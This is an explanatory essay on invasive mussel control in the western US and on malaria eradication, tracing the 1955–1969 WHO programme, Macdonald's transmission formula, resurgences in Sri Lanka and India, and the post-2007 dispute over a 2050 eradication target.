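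The copper has done serious harm. The dose was below the limit for drinking water, but crews removed six or seven tons of dead fish in 2023. Baldwin and colleagues found that the number of bottom-dwelling invertebrates fell by 52 to 94% along the 28 km they studied below the treatment. The department reported no measurable copper or impact 16 miles (26 km) downstream, but the researchers measured copper above the acute toxicity threshold at least 28 km downstream for more than two weeks.

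Officials justify this by the cost of doing nothing. The department estimates that if the invasion went unchecked, more than 1,700 downstream water users could together spend $69 million a year on treatment chemicals alone. The 2026 treatment budget is just over $3.5 million. The estimate comes from the agency asking for the money, and the Independent Economic Analysis Board (2010) found a wide range of cost forecasts for the Columbia Basin, which includes the Snake. Even if the true figure were a quarter as high, the state would save money by treating the river every year indefinitely, provided that this kept the mussels from spreading.

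The ecological objection to permanent treatment is stronger. Josh Johnson of the Idaho Conservation League supports the eradication attempt, but he told the Idaho Capital Sun that "we also can't just poison the river annually forever" (republished by East Idaho News as *Quagga mussels detected again in Idaho, but numbers are down*). After four years of treatment, Idaho will eventually have to decide how many more to attempt before the campaign becomes the open-ended control that Bomford and O'Brien warned about.

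### Boat inspections and the Colorado River

Inspecting boats is much cheaper than poisoning a river. Inspectors look for attached mussels and standing water, and clean suspect boats with water hot enough to kill any mussels they missed. According to East Idaho News' *Idaho poisoned Snake River for invasive mussels. Was it worth ‘heartbreaking’ loss?*, Idaho has inspected boats entering the state since 2009, but the mussels still arrived in 2023.

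Inspections delay infestations but rarely prevent them for good. Suppose ten contaminated boats reach a lake each year and each has a 1% chance of starting a population. The lake would stay clean for ten years on average. If inspectors stopped nine of every ten boats, it would stay clean for a hundred. But in a state with a hundred such lakes, about one would still become infested each year. Johnson wants Idaho to require a hot wash for every boat at all popular waters, which would lower the risk further at a considerable cost.

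Zebra mussels are spreading along the upper Colorado River. By July 2026 they had spread through several of Colorado's waterways, and Mullane (2026), in *What's the best way to keep zebra mussels from spreading in Colorado*, passed on official advice to clean boats and gear. KSL's *A costly invasive species appears to have made it to Utah's Colorado* reported that samples taken near Moab in June and July contained the first zebra mussel DNA from Utah's section of the river. DNA can drift downstream from mussels living elsewhere, and in September Utah officials increased their monitoring without declaring an infestation, according to Larsen (2026), in *Utah ramps up monitoring after zebra mussel DNA detected in Colorado River*. By 8 October, biologists had found the mussels themselves on the Utah side, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Utah wildlife officials find zebra mussels in Colorado River*.

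### What plants cannot protect

Chlorinating a pipe does not protect the lake outside it. Mussels feed by filtering water, and McCartney's figures suggest that dense beds can remove half to three quarters of the plankton by mass. In Saginaw Bay, western Lake Erie and Green Bay, they have eaten most of the small edible algae. The water is now clear enough for sunlight to reach the bottom, where plants grow in thick beds. Swimmers may prefer the clearer water, but young fish and the small animals they eat have lost much of their food. The mussels' waste also moves nutrients from open water to the bottom, which favours plants and algae near the shore. Mussels tend to reject blue-green algae, some of which are toxic, and surface blooms have become common in the waters they dominate.

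Native mussels suffer most directly. Zebra mussels attach to their shells until the native mussels can no longer open, close, burrow or feed, according to the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources. Native mussels can't quickly replace their losses because they take three to five years to mature, says Diane Waller of the US Geological Survey in Blakely (2020), *Zebra Mussels*. Native mussels have disappeared from Lake St. Clair, where the invasion was first recorded.

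Some of this damage may not be permanent. The ecologist David Strayer, who has studied the Hudson River for decades, told the American Museum of Natural History that his team had once expected the changes of the 1990s to "continue forever". They later saw some of the river's native animals begin to recover, although nobody had removed the zebra mussels.

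## The Global Malaria Eradication Programme and its abandonment

Malaria is a parasitic disease that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. In 1955 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a programme to eradicate it, chiefly by spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT. By 1969 transmission had ended in areas home to about 700 million people, but the programme had hardly reached tropical Africa, and malaria had returned to some areas where it had nearly been eliminated. The Assembly then accepted that many countries could only control malaria for the time being, and kept eradication as a distant goal.

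### Why eradication looked possible

People had sprayed houses against mosquitoes since the 1930s, but the pyrethrum they used had to be reapplied every week. DDT, which the US Army first used against malaria in the Second World War, stayed deadly on a wall for six months to a year. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on a wall after feeding, so spraying each house once or twice a year could kill them across large rural areas. Field trials showed that spraying could stop transmission and that malaria did not always return when the spraying stopped (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011, *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*).

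The programme sprayed to kill mosquitoes in order to eliminate the malaria parasite. If nobody caught malaria for a few years, existing infections would die out, and mosquitoes could then return without spreading the disease because they would find no infected people to bite. Advocates therefore argued that a short, expensive eradication campaign would cost less than controlling malaria forever.

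They also had a reason to hurry, because mosquitoes could become resistant to DDT. The first known case in a malaria-carrying species was in Greece in 1951. According to *The World Health Organization's changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019* (Litsios, 2020), WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, argued that resistance took several years to develop and that countries should finish spraying before it did.

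Fred Soper was one of the keenest advocates. In the 1930s he had worked on the campaign that cleared an invasive African malaria mosquito from Brazil. He now ran the health bureau for the Americas and had already committed it to eradicating malaria there, with money from the US State Department. The American malariologist Paul Russell told the 1955 Assembly that a worldwide campaign was under way whatever WHO decided. He also warned that malaria could make a population receptive to communism.

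Some delegates doubted that the plan could work in vast areas without good roads or health services. They also warned that people who had become partly immune through repeated malaria infections since childhood could lose this protection during a few years of spraying. If the spraying then stopped too soon, malaria might harm them more than it had before. Nobody had a good answer to these objections for tropical Africa, but the Assembly approved the programme by a large majority.

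### Macdonald's formula

The British malariologist George Macdonald provided a mathematical argument for spraying. His formula gives malaria's basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the value of R when nobody is immune:

R₀ = *m a*² *b* *p*ⁿ / (*r* × (−ln *p*))

The letters mean different things here than in the earlier formulas. *The Importance of Age Dependent Mortality and the Extrinsic Incubation Period* defines them as follows, counting only adult female mosquitoes because males don't bite.

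| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | Mosquitoes per person |
| *a* | Bites on people per mosquito per day |
| *b* | Share of infectious bites that infect the person bitten |
| *p* | Probability that a mosquito survives a day |
| *n* | Days the parasite must develop in a mosquito before a bite can pass it on |
| *r* | Daily rate at which infected people recover, so that an infection lasts 1/*r* days on average |

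The term −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm of *p*, is the mosquitoes' death rate.

The formula calculates how many people one infected person goes on to infect through mosquitoes. Mosquitoes bite the infected person *ma* times a day for 1/*r* days, and Macdonald assumed every bite infects the mosquito. A share *p*ⁿ of these mosquitoes live long enough for the parasite to develop. Each survivor then lives another 1/(−ln *p*) days on average and bites *a* people a day, infecting a share *b* of them. Multiplying these quantities gives R₀.

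Survival matters so much because a mosquito has to outlive the parasite's development and then keep biting. Suppose development takes ten days and spraying cuts daily survival, *p*, from 0.9 to 0.7. The share of mosquitoes that live ten days falls from 35% to under 3%, and the survivors' average remaining life falls from 9.5 days to 2.8. Together these changes reduce *p*¹⁰/(−ln *p*) from 3.31 to 0.079, about forty-fold.

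Other methods would have to be very thorough to match this. Draining half the breeding pools might halve *m*, which would only halve R₀. A forty-fold reduction would require removing nearly 98% of the mosquitoes. Preventing bites lowers R₀ more than removing the same percentage of mosquitoes, because R₀ depends on the square of *a*, but a forty-fold reduction would still require preventing about 85% of bites.

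The forty-fold figure is too low if spraying also reduces the number of mosquitoes. When new adults emerge at a constant rate, shortening their lives from 9.5 days to 2.8 also leaves fewer alive at any time, so R₀ falls about 140-fold in total. Smith and McKenzie's *Statics and Dynamics of Malaria Infection* likewise concluded that killing adults has a larger effect than Macdonald had proposed.

But a forty-fold reduction is not always enough. To take two hypothetical values, it would lower an R₀ of 20 to 0.5, and malaria would die out, but it would lower an R₀ of 200 only to about 5, and malaria would persist. Transmission was in fact much more intense in tropical Africa than in most of the places where DDT had succeeded. Macdonald's formula also assumes that bites are spread evenly across the population, when a few people receive a large share of them. And spraying only shortens the lives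 of mosquitoes that rest on treated walls. Those that rest outdoors are not at risk, so spraying every house could still break Landcare Research's first rule of eradication, that every individual must be put at risk.

When spraying stops, mosquito survival goes back to 0.9 and, by the formula, R₀ returns to its old value. A country with no malaria could therefore be as suitable for it as before the campaign, and an imported case could start an epidemic.

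Macdonald's influence on the programme is easy to exaggerate. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012) notes that he published his argument about mosquito survival in 1952 and repeated it in 1956 to justify DDT. He also helped draft the campaign's plan. But his theory required only that the reproduction number be kept below 1, while the programme sought to stop transmission completely. *Macdonald's Models*, a guide to his mathematics, attributes this stricter aim mainly to Soper.

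### The plan

The WHO expert committee that designed the campaign in 1956 defined eradication as ending transmission and removing the remaining infections in a campaign "limited in time", thoroughly enough that transmission would not resume. The committee applied the word to single countries, where the term today would be elimination. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes the four phases that each country was supposed to complete.

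| Phase | Main work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a national eradication service | When spraying begins |
| Attack | Spray every house in the malarious area | When surveys show that transmission has stopped, ideally by the fourth year |
| Consolidation | Stop spraying, then find and treat every remaining case | After three years without a local case |
| Maintenance | Watch for imported cases through the ordinary health service | When malaria is gone worldwide |

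In 1955 a regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told its board that eradicating malaria from a country would take a campaign of four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation.

One test for ending the attack phase was that no infants carried the parasite. Since infants can't have old infections, an infected infant is a sign of recent transmission. At first the committee gave only loose advice on when to stop spraying, but campaign managers demanded numbers, so it set a limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, which it later lowered to 0.1. The committee warned managers to consider local conditions too, but managers soon used the numbers as automatic thresholds.

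The plan left little room for local judgement. Countries could get international money only if they accepted WHO's goal and methods. Managers dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and at first saw no need to supplement spraying with antimalarial drugs. WHO preferred to train new, young staff because experienced malariologists tended to adapt the strategy to local conditions. Many people also believed that scientists already knew all they needed to, so money for malaria research dwindled.

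### Tropical Africa

In practice the global programme omitted most of Africa, the region with the worst malaria. In 1957 WHO's director for Africa referred to the region's "temporary exclusion" from the eradication plans, according to *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa during the early years* (2015). WHO's *Malaria Eradication Programmes in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (1960) said that WHO was advising every country where eradication was known to be technically feasible, a condition that allowed it to exclude Africa.

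WHO's leaders knew this was a problem. Candau said in 1959 that the money would be wasted unless the malaria problem was solved everywhere. In 1960 Prince Mohan Kaul, a WHO assistant director-general, told the Assembly that prospects in Africa looked much more hopeful, but a year later he said countries needed to develop health services first. WHO then created a "pre-eradication programme" to build those services. Cameroon's delegate pointed out in 1962 that this stage would probably take years, and that no country could move on until its neighbours were ready too.

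Soper accused WHO of using the new approach to move the cost of surveillance from the malaria budget to general health services, and he thought poor countries could not afford to build health services and eradicate malaria at the same time. He wanted specialised teams to clear one area after another until they had covered the world. His plan would have avoided the wait for health services, but he did not explain how spraying could stop transmission where R₀ was very high.

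Leaving Africa out also undermined the financial argument for the whole programme. The maintenance phase could not end while malaria survived anywhere, so even the most successful countries would have to watch for imported cases indefinitely. This costs much less than spraying every house, but it is a permanent expense, which eradication was supposed to avoid.

### Successes by region

Europe and the Americas had the most success in eliminating malaria. *From malaria control to eradication*, by Mendis, Rietveld and colleagues, counts 143 countries with malaria in 1950. By 1978, 37 of them were free of it, including 27 in Europe or the Americas. Many other countries, especially in Asia, greatly reduced malaria without eliminating it.

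By 1969, malaria transmission had ended in areas home to 700 million of the 1.8 billion people who had lived with the disease in 1955, according to Baird (2019), *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history*. In Africa south of the Sahara, it had ended for only about 4 million of the 220 million people in originally malarious areas, or less than 2%. Baird also cites an estimate that malaria deaths worldwide had fallen by 80%.

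DDT was only part of the reason malaria's range shrank. Nájera and colleagues observe that most of the reduction came in places that already had good control programmes, and that the countries WHO certified had not been highly malarious to begin with. Some rich, tourist-oriented islands have stayed free of malaria only by continuing expensive mosquito control. China, which was outside the programme, eliminated malaria from most of its territory by finding and treating cases through local health services and controlling mosquitoes where necessary.

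### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, seemed an ideal place for eradication. It was an island with one main malaria mosquito, which rested indoors after feeding and was a fairly inefficient carrier. The postal service could deliver a blood sample from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within a day. People also knew how deadly malaria could be, because an epidemic in 1934 and 1935 had killed about 80,000.

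Sri Lanka's government began spraying DDT in 1945, and cases fell so far that it reduced the spraying in 1954. Malaria then increased, and the government quickly sent the sprayers back, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*. The country joined the eradication programme in 1958. A survey of a fifth of all infants in May 1960 found none infected. In 1963 the country had only 17 cases, 6 local and 11 imported.

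Karunaweera and colleagues, drawing on the records of Sri Lanka's Anti-Malaria Campaign, report 17 cases in 1963 and increases in the following years. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* gives the same total and dates the start of the gradual rise to 1965. Mendis and colleagues almost certainly have the wrong year when they give a low of 18 cases in 1966.

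Spraying stopped in April 1963, except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months and crews resumed spraying in the affected places, but the country still entered the consolidation phase in 1964 and disbanded many of its spray teams. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* adds that officials had stopped using DDT partly to prevent resistance. The surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures, although malariologists had known for decades that the island had periodic epidemics.

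The epidemic began in 1967. Health workers reported 800 cases between July and September, mainly in new farming settlements and development projects. Infected people then took the parasite to a gem-mining centre and to the pilgrimage site of Kataragama, and visitors carried it across the country. Sources date the epidemic to either 1967–68 or 1968–69, probably depending on whether they count its early spread or its later stages. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* gives 537,700 registered cases for 1969 alone. Estimates for the whole epidemic range from 500,000 to 1.5 million.

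Only 58 people reportedly died in the epidemic. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* attributes this to the species responsible, *Plasmodium vivax*, which is much less deadly than *P. falciparum*. Annual cases still rose from 17 in 1963 to 537,700 in 1969, an average increase of more than fivefold each year.

Sri Lanka brought malaria back down but had another 400,700 cases in 1975. Health workers first found DDT-resistant mosquitoes there in 1969, and in 1977 the country switched to another insecticide, malathion. Large epidemics continued into the 1990s.

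### India

India had about 75 million malaria cases and 800,000 deaths in 1947, according to *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* (Sam, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024). India started a national control programme in 1953 and turned it into an eradication programme in 1958. By 1961 it reported fewer than 50,000 cases and no deaths. Cases then rose to nearly 350,000 in 1969 and peaked at 6.47 million in 1976.

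Historical accounts differ on how many malaria cases India had at the start. Mendis and colleagues cite an estimate of 110 million for 1955, higher than the figure for 1947 even though control had already begun. The early totals are rough estimates, while the later ones count only reported cases and miss many infections, so India's fall between 1947 and 1961 was probably smaller than the figures imply. The resurgence is better documented because the figures for both its low and its peak come from government case reports. Even at the peak, reported cases were less than a tenth of the 1947 estimate, so India had lost much of its progress but probably not all of it.

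Under the plan, officials concentrated on rural areas, but a study in Tamil Nadu found that towns had about 80% of the cases between 1964 and 1967. The government started a separate urban scheme only in 1971. Elsewhere, too few trained staff were looking for the remaining infections, DDT deliveries were irregular, and more mosquitoes were becoming resistant. Migration and large development projects also helped spread the disease.

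### Why malaria came back

Resistance to drugs and insecticides was a problem, but it doesn't explain every resurgence. By 1960, after reports of treatment failures in Venezuela and Thailand, researchers had confirmed that some parasites resisted chloroquine, the main treatment. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided contact with the insecticide. However, the 2012 review *Malaria resurgence* lists insecticide resistance as a suggested cause of only 14 of the 75 resurgences it covers. In Sri Lanka, officials detected resistance only after the epidemic had spread. Some resistance may have existed earlier, but the epidemic began several years after most spraying had stopped, so DDT could not have protected people even if every mosquito had been susceptible.

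The end of spraying and the slow response to new cases explain Sri Lanka's epidemic much better. WHO's plan called for countries to stop spraying once transmission had apparently ended, though historians often blame complacency. The plan then depended on health workers finding nearly every new infection before it spread. Macdonald's formula shows why they could miss so few infections, since mosquitoes could again live as long as they had before DDT.

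Many poorer countries did not have health services capable of such work. The programme had also built separate organisations for spraying, which often had little contact with local clinics or communities. *The Third Ten Years*, an official WHO history, quotes the organisation's 1973 admission that failing to develop basic health services was its "most signal failure". The lack of such services was probably the greatest obstacle in Africa after the intensity of transmission. It mattered less in Sri Lanka, which had a good reporting system but failed to act on the reports.

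The programme ran short of money early. The United States had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, but Litsios writes that Congress decided against further appropriations after 1961, and Nájera and colleagues date the end of US contributions to 1963. UNICEF's malaria spending had already peaked at $8.8 million in 1959. Countries therefore received less help just as they were entering the phase that required the most skilled work.

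The rigid plan made each of these problems harder to solve. By the time DDT failed, countries had neglected the older methods that might have replaced it, and researchers had developed few new ones. When a country reported that it had sprayed everywhere, officials tended to overlook signs of continuing transmission. Baird argues that the programme allowed only for complete success or utter failure. The need for a fallback seems the most important general lesson, because resistance, budget cuts and late discoveries of remaining infections were all foreseeable, even if nobody could predict where they would happen.

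### The decision of 1969

By 1967 more areas were having to return from the consolidation phase to the attack phase, and the World Health Assembly asked for a review of the strategy. This led to resolution WHA22.39, *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication*, which the Assembly adopted on 24 July 1969. Where eradication did not yet seem feasible, the resolution encouraged countries to control malaria with the means they had. It called such control "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication".

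The Assembly gave up the expectation that every country could soon eradicate malaria through one time-limited plan, but it did not formally abandon eradication as a goal. Baird calls the resolution a surrender, and Mendis and colleagues write that eradication was "abandoned in favour of malaria control". Both descriptions fit what happened to the worldwide campaign, which many delegates from developing countries had wanted to continue.

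WHO's malaria experts still regarded eradication as the long-term aim in 1970 and 1973. Resolutions did not stop mentioning it until 1975 and 1976. Halfdan Mahler, who had succeeded Candau as director-general, told a WHO committee in 1976 that it was probably "a mistake" to keep global eradication as the objective when it would be out of reach for decades. He favoured primary health care, in which local clinics and communities would deal with malaria along with other diseases. In 1980 WHO reduced its malaria eradication programme to a smaller unit.

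Control did not receive the steady support envisaged in the 1969 resolution. An economic crisis reduced funding in the early 1970s, and higher oil prices made insecticides more expensive. Severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey. Many programmes kept spraying the areas they had protected best, so resources went to places with less malaria. Settlers moving into forests in Brazil and Indonesia suffered large outbreaks, and a flourishing trade in antimalarial drugs helped drug resistance spread.

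In 1992 a ministerial conference adopted a Global Malaria Control Strategy, which WHO published in 1993 and the UN General Assembly later endorsed. By then control had become the main international policy in its own right.

### Whether the change of goal caused the decline

Baird blames the later resurgence partly on "resignation" after eradication failed. Some evidence supports this. Nájera and colleagues report that UNICEF and other major agencies withdrew from malaria programmes once they recognised that eradication would take a long time. India's cases also rose faster after 1969, growing by about 52% a year until 1976, compared with roughly 28% a year from 1961 to 1969.

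Most of the timing suggests that abandoning the eradication goal in 1969 did not cause the decline in malaria control. American funding, UNICEF's spending and Sri Lanka's spraying had all declined by 1964, when eradication was still the official goal everywhere. India's resurgence had also begun by 1969, and its programme kept the name "National Malaria Eradication Programme" into the 1980s. Despite this official aim, the programme had staff shortages and missed deliveries of DDT. Resistance, worsening finances and an epidemic gaining momentum could also explain the faster growth in cases after 1969.

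The way advocates had promoted eradication probably did more harm than the resolution. They had asked donors for a large investment that would soon make further spending unnecessary, and had dismissed control as primitive. The UNICEF official who promised a short campaign said that control and eradication were as different as night and day. After such claims, it was hard to persuade the same donors to pay for control with no end date. If WHO had kept promising rapid eradication after 1969, it might have retained some of their support for a few more years, but further failures would have made the promise less and less believable.

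Another argument is that the change in organisation did the damage. Mohyeddin Farid, a retired WHO malariologist, recalled a meeting in the early 1960s at which the head of the malaria programme tried to explain the move towards general health services. He put a full glass of water on a tray to represent the specialised campaign, then poured the water over the tray to show how the new approach would cover everyone. Farid replied, "In no time at all it will evaporate." Control did weaken in many countries, but the loss of money and experienced staff makes it hard to tell how much the reorganisation contributed.

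Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria by the route the 1969 resolution had described, continuing to control the disease through decades of epidemics and a civil war. Cases fell steadily from 1999. *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka* records no local cases from November 2012, and WHO certified the country as malaria-free in 2016.

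## The dispute over malaria eradication since 2007

In October 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria at a conference in Seattle, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, pledged her organisation's support. Two expert groups later studied whether eradication was feasible, and both reported in 2019. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* concluded that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050 and should commit to that date. A WHO advisory group backed the goal but refused to set a date, because it did not know how anyone would stop the last infections in tropical Africa.

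### How the goal returned

By 2007 malaria control had regained much of the funding it lost in the 1970s. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had started in 2002 and the US President's Malaria Initiative in 2005. Health workers also had better tools, including insecticide-treated bed nets, blood tests they could do on the spot, and drug combinations based on fast-acting artemisinin. The call for eradication was still bold. WHO's *Malaria eradication* (2020), the advisory group's full report, notes that no country was certified malaria-free between 1987 and 2007.

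Malaria declined over the next few years. By the estimates in that report, cases worldwide fell from 271 million in 2000 to 212 million in 2015, and deaths fell from 864,000 to 429,000. In 2015 the World Health Assembly adopted a strategy to cut the rates of illness and death by 90% by 2030 and to eliminate malaria from at least 35 more countries. The strategy's stated "vision" was a malaria-free world, and in 2017 WHO had to clarify that this meant eradication.

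Progress stalled almost as soon as the strategy began. *Malaria eradication within a generation* (Feachem, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the Lancet Commission's report, reports that cases rose in 55 countries between 2015 and 2017. Both expert groups were therefore considering eradication just as ordinary control was faltering. Richard Feachem co-chaired the Commission and also sat on the WHO group, whose work the Gates Foundation helped to fund.

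### What the two groups concluded

The Commission called eradication by 2050 "a bold but attainable goal". It wanted malaria gone from every country outside Africa by 2030 and from Africa over the following twenty years. Much of its advice was about management: many national programmes had poorly motivated staff and made little use of their own data, problems the Commission thought were cheap to fix. It also expected a steady supply of new drugs, insecticides and tests.

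The WHO group found no biological or environmental barrier that ruled out eradication. But it judged that nobody could yet write a reliable plan, and that without one nobody could set a target date or estimate the cost. It recommended rolling five-year and ten-year plans, followed by a time-limited campaign once the tools existed. One member dissented, rejecting the view that committing to a date was premature.

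### What the projections show

The WHO group's main evidence was a set of projections for Africa. The modellers combined expected changes in climate, land use, housing and urban growth with different levels of malaria control. In the last four scenarios in the table, they started with 80% coverage with all the existing tools and added new tools one at a time.

| Malaria control in Africa | Cases in 2050 (millions) |
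|---|---|
| Coverage stays at 2017 levels | 203 |
| Nets and effective drugs reach 80% coverage | 27 |
| The same, plus indoor spraying at 80% | 11 |
| Plus a vaccine that prevents infection | 9.3 |
| Plus monoclonal antibodies | 7.8 |
| Plus a vaccine that stops people infecting mosquitoes | 5.3 |
| Plus a longer-lasting drug combination | 4.4 |

Even the best of these leaves more than four million cases a year. In the first row, better housing and other trends would reduce the rate of malaria per person by more than a third between 2017 and 2050, but the number of cases would hardly change because Africa's population would grow so much.

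Feachem told Ravelo (2019, *Amid concerns, Lancet Commission eyes 2050 for malaria eradication*) that this did not contradict the Commission. The Commission's own models also projected that, with existing tools, malaria would persist in a belt of low transmission from Senegal to Mozambique. The Commission concluded that better management, new technology, more money and stronger leadership could clear that belt. The two groups therefore agreed about existing tools but disagreed about how far to rely on improvements that had not happened yet. The Commission's projections may also have been too optimistic, since MDedge's *Can we eradicate malaria by 2050?* reports that they did not capture growing resistance to drugs and insecticides.

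The WHO group also compared the areas that would still have malaria in 2050, under optimistic coverage, with those that would be clear. The biggest difference was how intense transmission had been in 2000, before nets and modern drugs were common. That year, an average of 61% of young children carried the parasite in the areas that would still have malaria, compared with 26% in the others. This fits Macdonald's formula, since a higher R₀ requires a larger cut in transmission. The share of mosquito bites indoors was the same in both groups, so outdoor biting, which Feachem and others stress, may not be what makes malaria so difficult to eliminate in these places.

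### What eradication would cost

*Financing Malaria Eradication*, a paper from the Lancet Commission on malaria eradication, puts the cost at more than $6 billion a year, about $2 billion more than the world was then spending. Governments of affected countries would provide $1.5 billion of the increase and donors the other $500 million. The Commission's press release described the total cost of eradication as unknown.

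The Commission's figure of "more than $6 billion" a year looks low. *Global investment targets for malaria control and elimination between 2016 and 2030* estimated that WHO's existing strategy, which aims only to cut malaria by 90%, would need $6.4 billion a year by 2020 and $8.7 billion by 2030. The Commission counted on better management to make money go further, and "more than $6 billion" could mean a larger sum. Still, it is hard to see why eradication should cost less per year than a 90% reduction.

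The WHO group estimated costs only for expanding control. Raising coverage to 90% by 2030 in the 29 worst-affected countries would cost an extra $34 billion over 15 years, add $283 billion to their economies, and prevent two billion cases and four million deaths. The group pointed out that these benefits would justify more control whether or not anyone attempted eradication.

Neither set of figures shows whether eradication is a better investment than permanent control. Mills, Lubell and Hanson (2008), in *Malaria eradication*, found that few studies had compared the two. Eradication is attractive because its benefits continue forever after its costs end. But the WHO group argued that any calculation of these benefits and costs must include the chance that the campaign fails, which the group had no basis for estimating.

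### The case for aiming at zero

Advocates of eradication say that permanent control would become less effective over time. Chen, Cooney and colleagues (2018), in *The Lancet Commission on malaria eradication*, argued that if the goal is anything short of eradication, parasites and mosquitoes will become increasingly resistant to the drugs and insecticides in use. Recent news supports them. Global Issues' *Malaria* (2025) quotes a warning that "red lights are flashing again" as drug-resistance mutations spread among parasites in Africa. Rai, in *Global malaria surge*, reports that insecticide resistance is making nets and spraying less effective.

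But resistance also threatens an eradication campaign, as it did the first one, and a new campaign would need tools that keep working for decades. So far, manufacturers have been able to replace tools as they weaken. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) states that newer types make up 84% of the nets now distributed. Advocates of eradication can answer that a successful campaign would end the need for replacements, which control would need indefinitely.

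Baird draws a different lesson from resistance. He thinks malaria programmes once again depend on a few products, with no fallback. Before DDT, the Indonesian malariologist Raden Soesilo found that larvae of the local mosquito peaked in flooded rice fields at particular times, and he had farmers flush the fields then. The share of people with enlarged spleens, a sign of repeated malaria, fell from about 90% to under 5% within a decade. Farmers on Java still follow the practice. If Baird is right, resistance will not erode every method of control, but someone has to work out methods like Soesilo's separately for each place.

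Funding is the other reason to doubt that control can last. Chen and colleagues noted that without eradication the effort would have to continue indefinitely, and donors' support has been unsteady. *Costs of Eliminating Malaria and the Impact of the Global Fund* (Zelman, Kiszewski and colleagues, 2014) reports that international funding grew more than 18-fold between 2000 and 2011 and then declined. Feachem told Ravelo that an open-ended goal leaves donors feeling that "this will go on forever". However, an eradication campaign would need larger budgets for several decades, and would need them most when few people were still dying of malaria.

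The best evidence for pursuing elimination comes from countries that have achieved it. The WHO group cited an analysis that found very few resurgences after elimination. The group took this to mean that stronger health systems and people's loss of immunity together help to keep malaria away, presumably because people without immunity fall ill and seek treatment. Smith, Cohen and colleagues likewise found that imported cases in such countries lead to very few local ones. By April 2026 WHO had certified 47 countries as malaria-free. Their success is a good reason to expect elimination to last in Africa once achieved, but it doesn't show whether elimination is achievable there, because most of tropical Africa is much more suitable for malaria than these countries were.

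The Commission also argued from fairness, writing in its *Core Conclusions* that without a push for eradication, poor communities, mainly in Africa, would go on suffering preventable sickness and death. The WHO group agreed that this was unjust but doubted that setting a date for eradication would end it sooner.

### The case against a deadline

The WHO group mainly feared a second failure. It concluded from the programme of 1955 to 1969 that nobody should promise eradication early to raise money, because donors and politicians tire when the date passes. Feachem, by contrast, told Ravelo that a firm date "actually encourages" donors, and encourages national governments even more. If progress was slow, he said, people could work harder or, as a last resort, move the date to 2055.

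There is some evidence for both positions. The polio campaign continued after missing its target year of 2000, so missing a deadline does not necessarily end a campaign. But the WHO group thought polio's repeated delays would make it harder to launch any other eradication campaign. WHO's malaria strategy also has dated targets. In 2016 WHO named 21 countries that might reach zero local cases by 2020, and in its 2020 report the advisory group expected at least ten countries to do so. The strategy's targets for cutting illness and death were already far out of reach. A deadline seems to help countries that are close to eliminating malaria and know what remains to be done, but this evidence does not show that it would help in places where nobody knows how to eliminate the disease.

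Critics also fear that a drive for zero would move money from the worst-hit places to those with hardly any malaria. WHO counted 37 countries with fewer than 1,000 cases each in 2024, so together they had less than one in 7,000 of the world's cases. Feachem (2014), in *Malaria 2050*, proposed to "shrink the map" by eliminating malaria from the margins, but he considered aggressive control in the heartland equally important. The WHO group wanted to start with the hardest places because it expected that starting with the easy ones would leave millions at risk for longer and reveal the worst obstacles only late in the campaign.

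Southern Africa shows why the margins and the heartland are difficult to separate. South Africa and eSwatini hoped to end local transmission by 2020 but failed, partly because infected people kept arriving from Mozambique. Mozambique chose to pursue elimination in its south, where it had the least malaria, while expanding control elsewhere. One purpose, according to *Setting the scene and generating evidence for malaria elimination in Southern Mozambique*, was to find out whether elimination was feasible.

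In the district of Magude, health workers combined treated nets, indoor spraying and mass drug administration (giving antimalarial drugs to everyone, whether or not they are ill). *The mosquito vectors that sustained malaria transmission during the Magude project* reports that transmission continued. This is the best practical evidence that existing tools are not enough. Magude is in the least malarious part of the country, so the same package would presumably fall further short in the north.

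### Whether new tools could reach zero

Supporters of a 2050 date accept that they need better tools, and some have become available since 2019. WHO approved the first malaria vaccines in 2021, and 25 countries are now introducing them, aiming to protect 10 million children a year. These vaccines can save many lives without bringing eradication much closer. In the WHO group's projections, adding a vaccine that prevents infection reduced African cases in 2050 by only about a sixth. The modellers thought new drugs and vaccines had little effect because the scenario assumed that 80% of patients were already getting effective treatment. A vaccine should make more difference at today's lower treatment coverage.

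WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) links newer nets and vaccines to the prevention of 170 million cases and a million deaths in 2024. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), a set of briefing slides, gives the same totals for malaria control as a whole and adds that rising living standards and urbanisation probably contributed. The new tools can therefore account for only part of the million deaths prevented.

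Gene drives might make a bigger difference. A gene drive is an engineered piece of DNA that a mosquito passes to nearly all of its offspring instead of half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it makes the insects infertile or unable to carry the parasite. People would not need to return every year, and the drive could reach mosquitoes that never touch a net or a sprayed wall. The WHO group listed genetic technologies among its research priorities, but its projections included no new methods of mosquito control, so they don't show how many of the remaining 11 million cases a gene drive could prevent. Mosquitoes might also evolve resistance to the drive.

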